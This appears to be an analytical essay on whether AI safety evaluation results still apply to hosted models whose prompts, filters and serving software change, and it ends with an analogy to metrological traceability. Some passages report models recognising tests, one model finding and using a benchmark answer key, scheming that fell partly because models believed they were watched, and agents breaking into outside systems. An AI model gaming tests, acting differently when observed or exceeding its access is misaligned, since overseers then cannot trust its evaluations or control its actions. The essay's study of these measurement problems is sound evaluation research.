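Outsiders can test how changes to a system prompt affected a model's answers if they have the old prompts. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through the API, using xAI's system prompts from different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by July 11 the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions. A business version without these prompts answered much more neutrally. The system prompt was the only component of the past configurations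 that the reporters could recover. After xAI removed the February instruction, Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed milder than they had been before xAI added it, so The Decoder suspected that there were other controls xAI had not disclosed.

In August 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving stack changed its models' output without new weights or a new prompt. The year before, the company's Jason Clinton had answered complaints that Claude 3 was getting worse by explaining that every server loaded the same file and ran the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," he wrote, in a comment that Willison (2024) recorded. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's incident log, dates one fault in Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, and another in Claude Haiku 3.5 and some Sonnet 4 requests from August 26 to September 5.

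Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three faults. One sent requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ (2025). Another, a misconfiguration, corrupted some outputs. The third made the system choose worse responses too often. The symptoms varied between platforms. Anthropic's internal checks did not catch the faults straight away, and the company found them only after numerous user reports, according to The Decoder. Nobody seems to have measured whether refusals changed.

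In 2026 the trouble was in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the product around the model. The company lowered the default reasoning effort to stop long delays. It introduced a fault that, in sessions left idle for over an hour, went on deleting the model's earlier reasoning at every turn. It also added an instruction to keep answers short. For a user of Claude Opus 4.6 who left the settings alone, the sequence was as follows:

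| Period in 2026 | Default effort | Deletion fault | Instruction to be brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 4 | High | No | No |
| March 4 to March 26 | Medium | No | No |
| March 26 to April 7 | Medium | Yes | No |
| April 7 to April 10 | High | Yes | No |
| April 10 to April 16 | High | No | No |
| April 16 to April 20 | High | No | Yes |
| From April 20 | High | No | No |

The setup changed six times in under seven weeks, while the model's name stayed the same and the API was unaffected. A message in the product explained the change of effort, so not all of the changes were silent. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of internal testing. When Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one by one and used a broader set of tests, one test showed that this line had lowered performance by 3%. Claude Code has its own version numbers, and Anthropic ties two of the repairs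 to particular releases. An evaluator who had recorded the release as well as the model would have had a better chance of working out later what they had tested.

### Reasons for changing a system without notice

OpenAI's Sunday-night change to the system prompt is a good argument against completely freezing the system behind a model's name. If the company had needed a new model name or a full round of evaluation first, users would have spent longer with a system that encouraged impulsive actions. Freezing a system also preserves its weaknesses, so if somebody discovers a jailbreak, everyone who relies on that system remains exposed to it.

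Providers may also have a reason to keep the details of a change private. Publicly describing a new filter helps the people it is meant to stop. Many other changes are routine maintenance, such as moving traffic between machines when demand rises, and few customers would read a notice about each one.

Some good safety practices make a model's name a less reliable guide to its configuration. After the problems with Claude Code, Anthropic promised to gradually roll out changes that might make the model less capable, so that it could catch problems early. During a gradual rollout, people using the same model name can have different configurations. OpenAI's tests of new models on a small number of ChatGPT users have the same effect.

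All this justifies making a change quickly, and sometimes without describing it, but it does not explain why the identifier has to stay the same. A provider could issue a new version number when it makes the change and explain the change later, or only to auditors. Outsiders have trouble even confirming that a change happened. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

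### What providers promise

Providers offer snapshots to customers who need stability. OpenAI's *Backward compatibility* warns developers to expect differences in behaviour between snapshots, and recommends pinned versions combined with the developer's own evaluations as the best way to get consistent output. The advice to keep evaluating implies that the pinned name may not be enough. Most ChatGPT users can't choose a snapshot, but after the GPT-4o episode OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT.

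Anthropic's 2025 documentation said that models with the same snapshot date "are identical across all platforms and do not change". That can be true of the weights but not of the service. In August 2025, faults in the serving infrastructure meant that the same snapshot could give different results on different platforms. Anthropic's newer documentation distinguishes the two, promising a fixed snapshot but not fixed software around it. Google promises even less about its stable models.

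Some researchers would accept less than a full description of the configuration. In *Feature Request*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for a dated snapshot of GPT-5's chat model. The user did not mind if the built-in system prompt stayed secret, as long as the model's behaviour didn't change after researchers published their results.

If the configurations in the set S differ only in their weights, a snapshot is probably stable for as long as the provider offers it. For a harmful-answer rate, S should also include configurations with different filters and serving software, and no provider mentioned here promises stability in that case.

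### The survey of OpenAI's fingerprint field

Responses from OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface can include an identifier finer than a snapshot, called system_fingerprint. OpenAI describes this short code as identifying the backend configuration behind the response, and advised developers to treat a new code as a sign that the system had changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the field could serve as a stable reference. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, they collected 69,600 observations, 11,600 for each of six model names. For each measurement, they sent 100 identical requests to one name, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed, a number that controls the random draws. They sent all the requests from one account in the United States, over one stable internet address. They deliberately varied only the time, so they attribute any variation in the field to changes on OpenAI's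 side.

| Name in the request | Kind of name | Different values of the field | Share of the commonest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Snapshot | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Snapshot | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Snapshot | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Snapshot | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 223 | 7.2% |

The chance that two randomly chosen responses have the same value cannot exceed the share of responses with the most common value. So even for the model name with the most consistent values, two random responses from the two months would have the same value less than 19% of the time. Dated snapshots were somewhat more consistent than the aliases, but none came close to having a single value.

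The field's values appear to carry some information about the model. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 values with the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and gpt-4.1 shared 156 with its own dated snapshot, which fits OpenAI's account of which snapshots the aliases pointed to. The other two snapshots shared no values with any other name. The values also appear to reflect a great deal besides the model, and OpenAI has never publicly documented exactly what. It now marks the field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer Responses interface, so developers are losing this imperfect signal.

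### Testing the argument

Set out as premises, the case for worrying about all this runs roughly as follows.

1. A later party can rely on a safety result only after establishing that the system now in use is the one the evaluator tested.
2. For a hosted model, the later party has only the provider's identifiers with which to establish this.
3. Those identifiers lead to materially different configurations at different times or for different users.
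4. Therefore safety results about hosted models are unbound, and later parties cannot rely on them.

The survey's numbers make its support for the third premise look stronger than it is, because a new value of the field need not mean new behaviour. It might reflect a different group of machines, or a new build of the software that computes the same thing. The survey reports codes but no data on refusals, so it shows that a label is unstable without showing whether the system's safety is too. Ristea and Mavroudis call an identifier unstable when it leads to "materially different" configurations, and finding 223 codes is not evidence of 223 materially different systems.

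However, Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints when they monitored 189 model endpoints at ten providers for more than four months in 2025. Every hour, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave for the first token of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes, all on other providers' endpoints. The OpenAI endpoints included gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which produced 129 different codes in the later survey.

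This doesn't prove that OpenAI's snapshots stayed the same. The researchers counted only large shifts, in which the average token became more or less probable by a factor of at least about 2.7, and a new output filter might not affect the first token of a reply to "x". They observed OpenAI's endpoints for a combined 6.9 years and found no large changes, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.4 per endpoint per year. The observations also ended before the survey began. Still, they make it hard to read the codes as a count of changes in behaviour.

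An outsider who sees a new code can't tell whether it reflects a new data centre or a new filter. This supports a weaker conclusion than the one above, because the results may well still hold, but nobody outside the company can tell from the name whether they do. Part of the confusion comes from the definition of a bound claim, which requires only that the configuration stays the same, whereas an auditor needs to know that it has. If a provider never changes its system but offers no evidence of this, the claim meets the definition, but the auditor still can't tell whether the results apply.

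The cases are better evidence for the third premise, because the behaviour changed in each one. They cannot show how often this happens. They became known because users complained or the effects were embarrassing, so the changes were probably larger than usual, and there may be many small, unnoticed ones.

The second premise is too strong. Outsiders can compare a system's answers over time (behavioural fingerprinting), and a provider can supply signed evidence of what it ran (attestation). The Times could test old versions of Grok's prompt. But most readers of a safety result have only the name as evidence.

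### A service as a process

The first premise assumes that a safety result has to be about one fixed configuration. Manufacturers often make claims about a process instead. A bolt factory, for example, measures a sample from every shift to check that the process stays within limits, rather than certifying each bolt. An evaluator could likewise claim that a service's harmful-answer rate stayed below some level from March to August, even if the provider changed the system during that time.

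Suppose the evaluator sends 1,000 requests every week and usually gets 12 harmful answers. By chance alone, the count would vary with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.012 × 0.988), or about 3.4. A control chart conventionally sets its limits three standard deviations from the average, so a count of 23 or more would trigger an investigation. If the true rate doubled to 2.4%, a given week would have about a 60% chance of triggering one. If it rose to 1.8%, the chance would be only about one in seven.

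For small, lasting changes there is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. Chauvin and colleagues suggest it as a possible improvement to their own monitoring. The evaluator keeps a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 15)

Here xₜ is the week's count, and 15 is halfway between the usual 12 and the 18 that the evaluator wants to detect. The total keeps falling back to zero at the usual rate, but grows by about 3 a week at 1.8%. If the alarm is set to go off when the total exceeds 10, the evaluator would detect the rise after roughly four weeks on average, instead of seven.

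Claims about a service as a whole fit the framework of Ristea and Mavroudis better than one might expect, because stability is relative to the configurations that matter for the claim. A public name and a pair of dates identify the service quite well, so the claim can be bound to it even if the provider changes the filters every night.

The chart covers only what the evaluator samples. An evaluator who tested GPT-4o every Wednesday in April 2025 would have missed the sycophantic version, because it arrived on a Thursday and was gone by the following Tuesday. Daily testing would have helped only if the test measured sycophancy. An evaluator who uses one account may also miss a problem confined to another region or platform.

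Some claims are not suited to repeated sampling. If experts need weeks to find out whether a system can help someone attack a computer network, they cannot repeat the work every week. Their finding has to be about a configuration that does not change, or at least one that people can identify later.

In a factory, the people who draw the chart usually know when someone has replaced a machine or changed a supplier, so they can look there first when a measurement goes wrong. Outside evaluators of a hosted model don't have this knowledge. Only the provider does, and even the provider can struggle to find a fault. According to The Decoder, Anthropic planned continuous monitoring and more sensitive tests after the faults of 2025. But when users complained about Claude Code the following spring, Anthropic's evaluations at first failed to reproduce the problems, and one of the three faults took more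 than a week to track down.

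## Whether the tested version is the released version

The changes described so far came after release, but a safety result may not apply to the product even at release. The developer may have tested an earlier version of the weights, or the final weights with different safeguards or a different system prompt from those the public gets. Even if the configurations match exactly, the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

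### Earlier checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. Some safety tests take weeks, so a developer that wants results before release may have to start on an earlier checkpoint than the final one. In its December 2024 system card for o1 (the safety document published with a model), OpenAI disclosed that outside testing and its own tests for catastrophic risks had used a near-final checkpoint. OpenAI judged that the results still applied because later training had mainly improved how the model followed instructions and formats. It also warned that figures for the production model might vary slightly with system updates, final parameters and the system prompt.

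Two cases from 2025 show how much the tested and released versions can differ, though neither involved a safety test. In April, Meta advertised that Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta's announcement said that this was an experimental chat version. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, and 87.5% with far more computation. The o3 that OpenAI released the following April was a different model, tuned for use in products, and scored 53% at medium effort. ARC Prize now calls the earlier model o3-preview.

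In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded which developers had run their final safety tests on the version they released. It also collected details of what the companies gave outside testers.

| Developer and model | Final tests on the released version? | What outside testers received |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Early or pre-release snapshots |
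| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Yes | Early checkpoints and final launch candidates |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No statement | A preview version with safety filters off |
| Meta, Llama 4 | No statement | No outside testing mentioned |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Yes | At most, a model without safety training or filters |

Of the three Chinese developers in the same comparison, only Z.ai has a "yes". A "yes" comes from the entry on biological and chemical risks, concerns only the last round of testing, and refers to the model version, not the prompt and filters around it. xAI also made the statement in its own answers to a survey. A missing statement doesn't show that the versions differed.

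Outside testers are in a weaker position than the developer to confirm that the version they tested is the one released. According to the Future of Life Institute, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got access to an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 22, 2025, a week before the date in the released snapshot's name. Outside organisations sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings so that the company could reproduce them and compare snapshots with the final version. This is a sensible way to carry a result over to the released model, but the developer makes the comparison, so that step isn't independent.

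OpenAI's terms for GPT-5 produced a similar trade-off. Testers could publish without the company's approval if they tested the deployed model after its release, but they needed approval to publish work done before release. Only the earlier work could influence the launch, and some of it was on checkpoints that were never released.

### One set of weights, two products

Anthropic's newest releases reverse the usual problem, because two names refer by design to the same weights with different safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations have to apply for access.

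For the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos 5.1, not on Fable 5.1, the version open to the public. When it launched the original pair, Anthropic reported results from an automated alignment assessment of Mythos 5 and reasoned that Fable 5's alignment would be similar because the two shared an underlying model.

That inference is reasonable for requests that never trigger a safeguard, but for the others, Fable 5 is a different system. Its classifiers passed those requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so a user could get an answer from another set of weights. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 scored broadly like Mythos 5 where the classifiers stayed inactive and like Opus 4.8 where they were triggered.

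The fallback also affects harmless work. The developer paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points to a 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer's command line. Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks were not about cybersecurity. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's attack tests succeeded against the fallback model, which a test of Mythos alone would never have reached. Because adding a safeguard can also add a weakness, there is good reason not to treat the less protected version as a stand-in for the public one.

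System prompts raise the same problem. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had become worse in some ways at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and saw room for improvement in some areas of child safety. It largely fixed these issues by updating the Claude app's system prompt, and planned to address them in training later models. But the app's prompt does not apply to the API, so for a firm that builds a service for teenagers on the API, the relevant results are those from before the updates.

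A result obtained with every safeguard on can also go out of date quickly. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of requests blocked by Fable 5's biology safeguards by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. The system card dated from June, so its results on refusals of biology questions were for much stricter filters.

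The safeguards may also be missing on a route nobody considered. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes the company's disclosure that its bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. A claim that Anthropic's models run behind such classifiers was false for these contractors, though they were not the public. In its August risk report, the company also downgraded its February verdict.

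### Why testers switch safeguards off

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities prefer to test models without safeguards because refusals hide what a model can do. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators the versions with the fewest safety measures. AISI's *Incident Report* describes testing under "deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. OpenAI says the classifiers were disabled to measure "underlying capability".

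A capability result measured without filters matters to anyone who has to plan for the safeguards failing. Someone may find a jailbreak, steal the weights or gain access meant for vetted customers, or the provider may loosen a filter. The result still applies if the filters change, because it never depended on them.

It is tempting to read such a result as a ceiling on what the public product can do. Let A be the highest success rate that anyone could get from the model without safeguards, B the highest rate with safeguards on, and M the rate that the evaluator measured without them. If safeguards only ever block or weaken answers, then

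B ≤ A and M ≤ A

A determined user may still get more out of the protected product than the evaluator got out of the unprotected model, because the evaluator may have used a poor scaffold or stopped too early. So although a successful test proves that the model can do the task, a failed test is much weaker evidence that the public can't use it to do the task.

Results from tests with safeguards off also don't show how well the safeguards work. To measure that, an evaluator has to run the same tasks with the safeguards on and count how many still succeed.

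### The Zero Energy cyber range

A good example is AISI's report of December 1, 2026, on its cyber range Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models started on a machine with network access but no login details for the company's systems. They had to recover the password hash of an administrator in the research part of the network, and AISI had not planted a route for them to find.

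GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median time and cost per run were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. To succeed, the models designed experiments, built or repaired their own tools, and used their knowledge of cryptography and operating system internals.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the models were tested with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not reflect how they perform with safeguards on, as in public deployment. The test also differs from a real attack through the public service in other ways, and some of the differences would make a real attack harder than the test while others would make it easier.

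| Condition in the test | Likely effect on the models' success |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Raised it |
| No security team, human or AI, responded to the attack | Raised it |
| A router fault let the models reach protected services from outside | Raised it |
| Credential Guard, a Windows defence against password theft, was off | Raised it |
| No real users to deceive and no neglected old systems to exploit | Probably lowered it |
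| No human expert guided the models | Lowered it |
| No cloud identity services, which most organisations use | Unclear |

The router fault is the most awkward entry because AISI did not intend it. It let the models spoof connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could skip breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. A description based on the plan would have been wrong, as it would have been for the cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration connected to the internet. AISI found and published the fault, so readers can take it into account.

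The finding is only that the two Astra models can compromise this network from this starting point when safeguards are off and nobody is defending it. That is still alarming, and AISI thinks it supports the "Critical" cyber rating that OpenAI gave both models. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more reliable than the success rate, because that model also ran without safeguards and made no progress. It is still unknown what a ChatGPT subscriber could do to a company with a security team.

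AISI had described its usual conditions in much the same way after incidents earlier in the year in which agents in its tests acted against real people and organisations. In a statement quoted by CyberScoop, it said these conditions "do not reflect how frontier models are made available to the public". A result from such conditions is misleading only when somebody repeats it without mentioning them.

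### Voting questions on the API and on the web

A dispute before the November 2026 US midterm elections concerned the reverse problem, a test meant to describe the public product. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a test of how seven chatbots answered questions about voting. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that 14% of October's answers on the practicalities of voting were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

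Anthropic objected that part of the test had used the developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that its tests on the web had produced comparable results.

The objection is plausible. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) lists directing people to accurate voting information as one purpose of the company's election safeguards. It also reports that about 0.51% of US conversations in the Claude app concern elections or voting specifically. Voters use the app, so a warning to voters should be based on tests of the app.

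If the nonprofit's web results really were comparable, though, the objection loses most of its force. How much it loses depends on how many questions the testers asked. Suppose they asked 100 by each route and the true error rate was one in three on both. The measured rates could easily differ by up to 13 percentage points by chance, so testers could miss a useful safeguard and call the results "comparable". Asking the same questions by both routes on the same day, and publishing both error counts, would do more to settle the matter than either side's statement.

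The API result still has some use even if Anthropic is right. A newspaper that builds a voting guide on the API would get the system the nonprofit tested, perhaps with the newspaper's own prompt added. But it would be a mistake to report a single error rate for both products under the name Claude.

### When the model recognises the test

An evaluator can test the released weights with the public prompt, filters and tools and still measure a rate that is wrong for ordinary users. The configuration determines how the system responds to each input, but not which inputs it receives. A thousand blunt requests from a new account, with no earlier conversation, look little like ordinary use, and the model may respond differently because of that.

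Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, published in May, give this gap a definition:

ED = P_T − P_D

P_T is the rate of a behaviour when a model performs a set of tasks in test-like contexts, and P_D is the rate for the same tasks in contexts like ordinary use. Each behaviour has its own differential between the two rates, so a model could have a large one for deception and none for arithmetic. The definition requires only that the context affects the behaviour, not that the model is "aware" of anything.

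There is fairly good evidence that models can recognize when they are being tested. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed which benchmark it was on while working on BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, then found the answer key and used it. Anthropic has also developed a method for turning a model's internal states into readable text. Using this method, it found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a programming benchmark and 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Models mention that they may be in a test less often than their internal states show signs of recognizing one. In one alignment test, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned the possibility in about 9% of transcripts.

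Vishwarupe and colleagues stress that evidence of a model recognising a test does not show that it behaves differently as a result. The best evidence for a change in behaviour comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which trained models not to scheme (pursue hidden aims by covert means). After the training, the models took covert actions less often but reasoned more about whether they were being tested. Covert actions increased when the researchers suppressed this reasoning and decreased when they introduced it, so part of the apparent improvement depended on the models believing they were being tested. The size of this effect in ordinary use is unknown, because the experiments that suppressed the reasoning were still tests.

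If a model recognises tests as often as the 16% figure suggests, a result like the 1.2% rate could be slightly or greatly too low. Suppose the model recognises 160 of 1,000 harmful requests as a test and refuses all of them for that reason, so that the 12 harmful answers come from the other 840. If it would otherwise have given harmful answers to the 160 at the same rate as to the rest, the rate in ordinary use is 12/840, or 1.4%, and the difference hardly matters. If it would have complied with all 160, the rate is 172/1,000, or 17.2%. An evaluator who knows only how often the model recognises a test cannot tell where between these figures the true rate lies.

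More testing of the same kind doesn't help, as Vishwarupe and colleagues prove with two imaginary models. One always shows a behaviour in test-like contexts and never in ordinary ones, while the other shows it half the time in both. Both score 50% when averaged over an equal mixture of the two contexts, although the differential between the contexts is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second. An evaluator can tell the models apart only by scoring the two contexts separately.

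The damage depends on what somebody wants to claim.

| Claim | Example | If behaviour differs between tests and ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The model can break into this network | Still holds for the conditions of the test |
| Prevalence | 1.2% of answers to such requests are harmful | Weaker: at best a range or a one-sided limit |
| Threshold | The model schemes in at most 10% of cases | May be false even though the test result is under the limit |

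In the paper's example of a failed threshold, a model schemes in 5% of test cases, and other evidence puts the differential at −20 percentage points. The rate in ordinary use is therefore 5 − (−20) = 25%, above the limit of 10%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why Zero Energy is less exposed to this problem than a test of honesty. A model that breaks into a cyber range has shown that it can, even if it recognised the range, whereas good behaviour in a test of honesty may be a response to the test itself.

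A test can also overstate the danger. A model that treats its surroundings as unreal, as the Claude models that broke into outside systems did, may take risks that it would avoid elsewhere.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose estimating the differential by replaying test tasks in realistic contexts on the same model version. The evaluator removes suspected cues one at a time, such as a benchmark's typical formatting, and keeps only those whose removal changes the behaviour enough to affect the claim. The judge must score the same answer the same way in both contexts, or a quirk of the judge would look like a change in the model's behaviour. So far the authors have applied the method only to published incidents, without new measurements.

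The replay requires the same configuration in both halves of the comparison. If the provider changes the model between them, the evaluator can't separate the effect of the context from the effect of the change. The method also needs a defensible account of ordinary use, and some tests, including many custom-built attack scenarios, have no counterpart in ordinary use. For these, the method leaves the differential undetermined. Even a developer with access to the model's internal states may not know how often it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

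Outside evaluators also usually lack the developer's records of how people use the model. If the developer alone decides what counts as ordinary use, it can choose contexts in which its model does well. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to take part in that choice and others to be able to contest it.

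## What metrological traceability requires, and what it can mean for a safety test

Metrology, the science of measurement, uses metrological traceability as a strict criterion for whether people can rely on a result that somebody else obtained at another place and time. The standard definition is entry 2.41, *metrological traceability*, in the International Vocabulary of Metrology, published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). A measurement result is traceable if someone can relate it to a reference "through a documented unbroken chain of calibrations", each of which adds to the uncertainty of the result.

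### From a bag of flour to the kilogram

Suppose a baker weighs a bag of flour on a kitchen scale, and the display shows 1,005 g. The measurand, the quantity the baker intends to measure, is the bag's mass. In metrology, a measurement result consists of a value and an uncertainty, so the 1,005 g alone is not yet a result.

To get one, the baker has to calibrate the scale, which means comparing it with something of known value and using the comparison to correct later readings. The baker puts a 1 kg brass weight on the scale, and the display shows 1,003 g. The scale therefore reads about 3 g too high, so the corrected mass of the flour is 1,002 g. The baker knows the brass weight's value because a laboratory compared it with a better weight, whose value the laboratory knows from a national measurement institute.

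The chain ends at the reference, which here is the definition of the kilogram. The kilogram used to be defined by a single metal object, the international prototype, which was taken out of storage only about once every 50 years. *Metrological Traceability* (Possolo, Bruce and Watters, 2021), a note from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that laboratories can now realise the kilogram themselves with a Kibble balance, an instrument that links mass to a fixed constant of nature. The chain is unbroken if all these comparisons took place, and documented if an outsider can check the records.

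Each comparison leaves some doubt about the mass of the flour. Suppose the certificate for the brass weight gives a standard uncertainty of 0.05 g, rounding to the nearest gram adds 0.29 g, and repeated weighings of the same bag scatter by 0.5 g. The usual rule for combining independent contributions, given in *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (Piano, 2026), is to square them, add them and take the square root.

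√(0.05² + 0.29² + 0.5²) = 0.58 g

Doubling this gives an interval that should contain the true mass about 95% of the time, so the baker can report 1,002 g ± 1.2 g. Metrologists call the list of contributions an uncertainty budget. Some entries come from the statistics of repeated measurements (Type A), and others from certificates, specifications or expert judgement (Type B).

Traceability is a property of results, and Possolo and colleagues insist that it does not apply to instruments, laboratories or companies. If a baker uses a calibrated scale on a thick carpet, the calibration certificate does not make the displayed weight traceable.

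A claim of traceability must also specify the reference and when it was used. "Checked against a 1 kg weight" is incomplete without a date, because the brass weight may have picked up grease or lost metal since the laboratory last measured it.

Traceability also doesn't make a result good enough for a given purpose. A scale whose readings vary by 50 g can give a traceable result if the baker reports the 50 g as uncertainty. That result may be precise enough for a large batch of bread, but a pharmacist could not use it. JCGM adds that a traceable result may still contain mistakes.

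Traceability also has a quite different everyday meaning, document traceability, which is a recorded history. The batch number on the bag lets the mill find out where the grain came from, but not the bag's mass. A complete log of a safety test, with the model's name, the time of every request and the version of the test code, also provides document traceability. The log can show which judge model marked 12 of the 1,000 answers as harmful, but not how often that judge is wrong.

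### The elements of a valid claim

Possolo and colleagues list six elements that every valid traceability claim shares. The provider of a result has to supply them, and the user has to decide whether they are adequate. The right-hand column below shows one way to apply them to a safety test.

| Element | Bag of flour | Harmful-answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined property | The mass of this bag | The share of answers that are harmful under a stated rubric, for a stated configuration and set of requests |
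| A complete description of the measuring system | The scale and how the baker used it | The judge model with its version, prompt and settings, and the scoring code |
| A value with a documented uncertainty | 1,002 g ± 1.2 g | A corrected rate with an uncertainty budget |
| A complete specification of the reference at the time of comparison | The brass weight, its certificate and the date | The version of the rubric, the labelled answers and the date of labelling |
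| A programme of checks on the measuring system | A second weight, put on the scale every week | Regular rescoring of answers with known labels |
| A programme of checks on the reference | Inspection of the brass weight for damage | Evidence that the human raters applied the rubric consistently |

An evaluator who publishes 1.2% next to a model's name has supplied the value and almost nothing else on this list.

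### A reference for things that people count

A harmful-answer rate is one count divided by another, so no unit of the International System (SI) can serve as its reference. Possolo and colleagues discuss a close parallel from medicine, in which a laboratory technician examines 100 white blood cells and finds 63 neutrophils, a common type. The conventional view is that such a count is traceable to the number one, but they consider this view as unproductive as remarking that 63 × 1 = 63.

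In their account, counting requires two standards, the sequence of whole numbers and a definition of the thing to be counted. Technicians can go wrong with the definition, because two people with different ideas of a neutrophil will get different counts from the same slide. Neutrophils vary, so the definition may need a varied collection of images together with identifying features, such as a nucleus with several lobes. The count also needs an uncertainty. Under the Poisson model, in which a count's standard deviation is its square root, the technician would report 63 neutrophils give or take 8.

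A category can also be a measurand. To place a mineral on the Mohs hardness scale, a geologist scratches it against reference minerals ranging from talc to diamond. The result is traceable to a reference the relevant community accepts, though not to the SI.

For harmful answers, the counterpart of the image collection is a rubric, a written definition of harm with agreed examples, including borderline ones. A calibration chain could then run as follows:

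1. Experts agree on the rubric and its examples, which are the reference.
2. Trained raters apply the rubric to a set of answers. These labelled answers play the part of the brass weight.
3. The judge model scores the same answers, and the evaluator works out how often its verdicts differ from the labels. This is the calibration.
4. The judge scores the answers of the system under test, and the evaluator corrects the count for the judge's known errors.

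Most of these pieces already exist in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. Its assessment standard defines 12 kinds of hazard and gives rules for rating answers. Three people labelled each answer in the data used to train the automatic evaluator, and the majority decided the label. The evaluator combines the verdicts of several models.

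MLCommons keeps the identity of those models and the rule for combining them secret, because a developer could otherwise use them as a filter and get a perfect score without having a safe system. This precaution is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking part of a chain that should be documented. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement could check it for them.

A judge still needs calibration even if it has been given the rubric. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a comparison of ways to score harmfulness, tested judges on empty promises such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide after it. One judge was explicitly instructed to treat such answers as harmless, but it gave them an average score of 0.961, where 1 is the most harmful.

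Such errors also vary by subject. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges are better at recognising explicit content such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also found that accuracy varied by category, and warns that evaluations may be biased towards harms that are easy for judges to classify. A single pair of error rates for all 1,000 answers can therefore hide the fact that a judge misses almost all unsafe answers in one area.

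### Where the tested configuration belongs

The four steps don't include the weights, system prompt or filters of the system under test. These belong to the definition of the measurand, as "this bag" does in the baker's case. The flour is not part of the chain that connects the scale to the kilogram. Even a perfectly calibrated scale measures only the bag placed on it, and labelling that bag correctly doesn't make the scale accurate.

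A quantity can have more than one correct value if its definition leaves out a relevant detail. *Titanic overconfidence* (2026), a paper on measurement in chip manufacturing, gives the example of the width of a line on a chip. The line may be wider at the bottom than at the top, so instruments that measure at different heights can disagree without any of them being wrong. The paper calls such a quantity an ambiguous measurand, one that "admits a range of correct values".

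A named model's harmful-answer rate is ambiguous in this sense. In the earlier invented example, 1.2% was correct for the service with both filters on, and 7.5% was correct for the model alone on the requests that reached it. Calibrating the judge better would not have brought the two figures closer together. An evaluator has to describe the configuration well enough that the rate has one correct value, and calibrate the judge well enough to get near that value.

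### Correcting the count of 12 in 1,000

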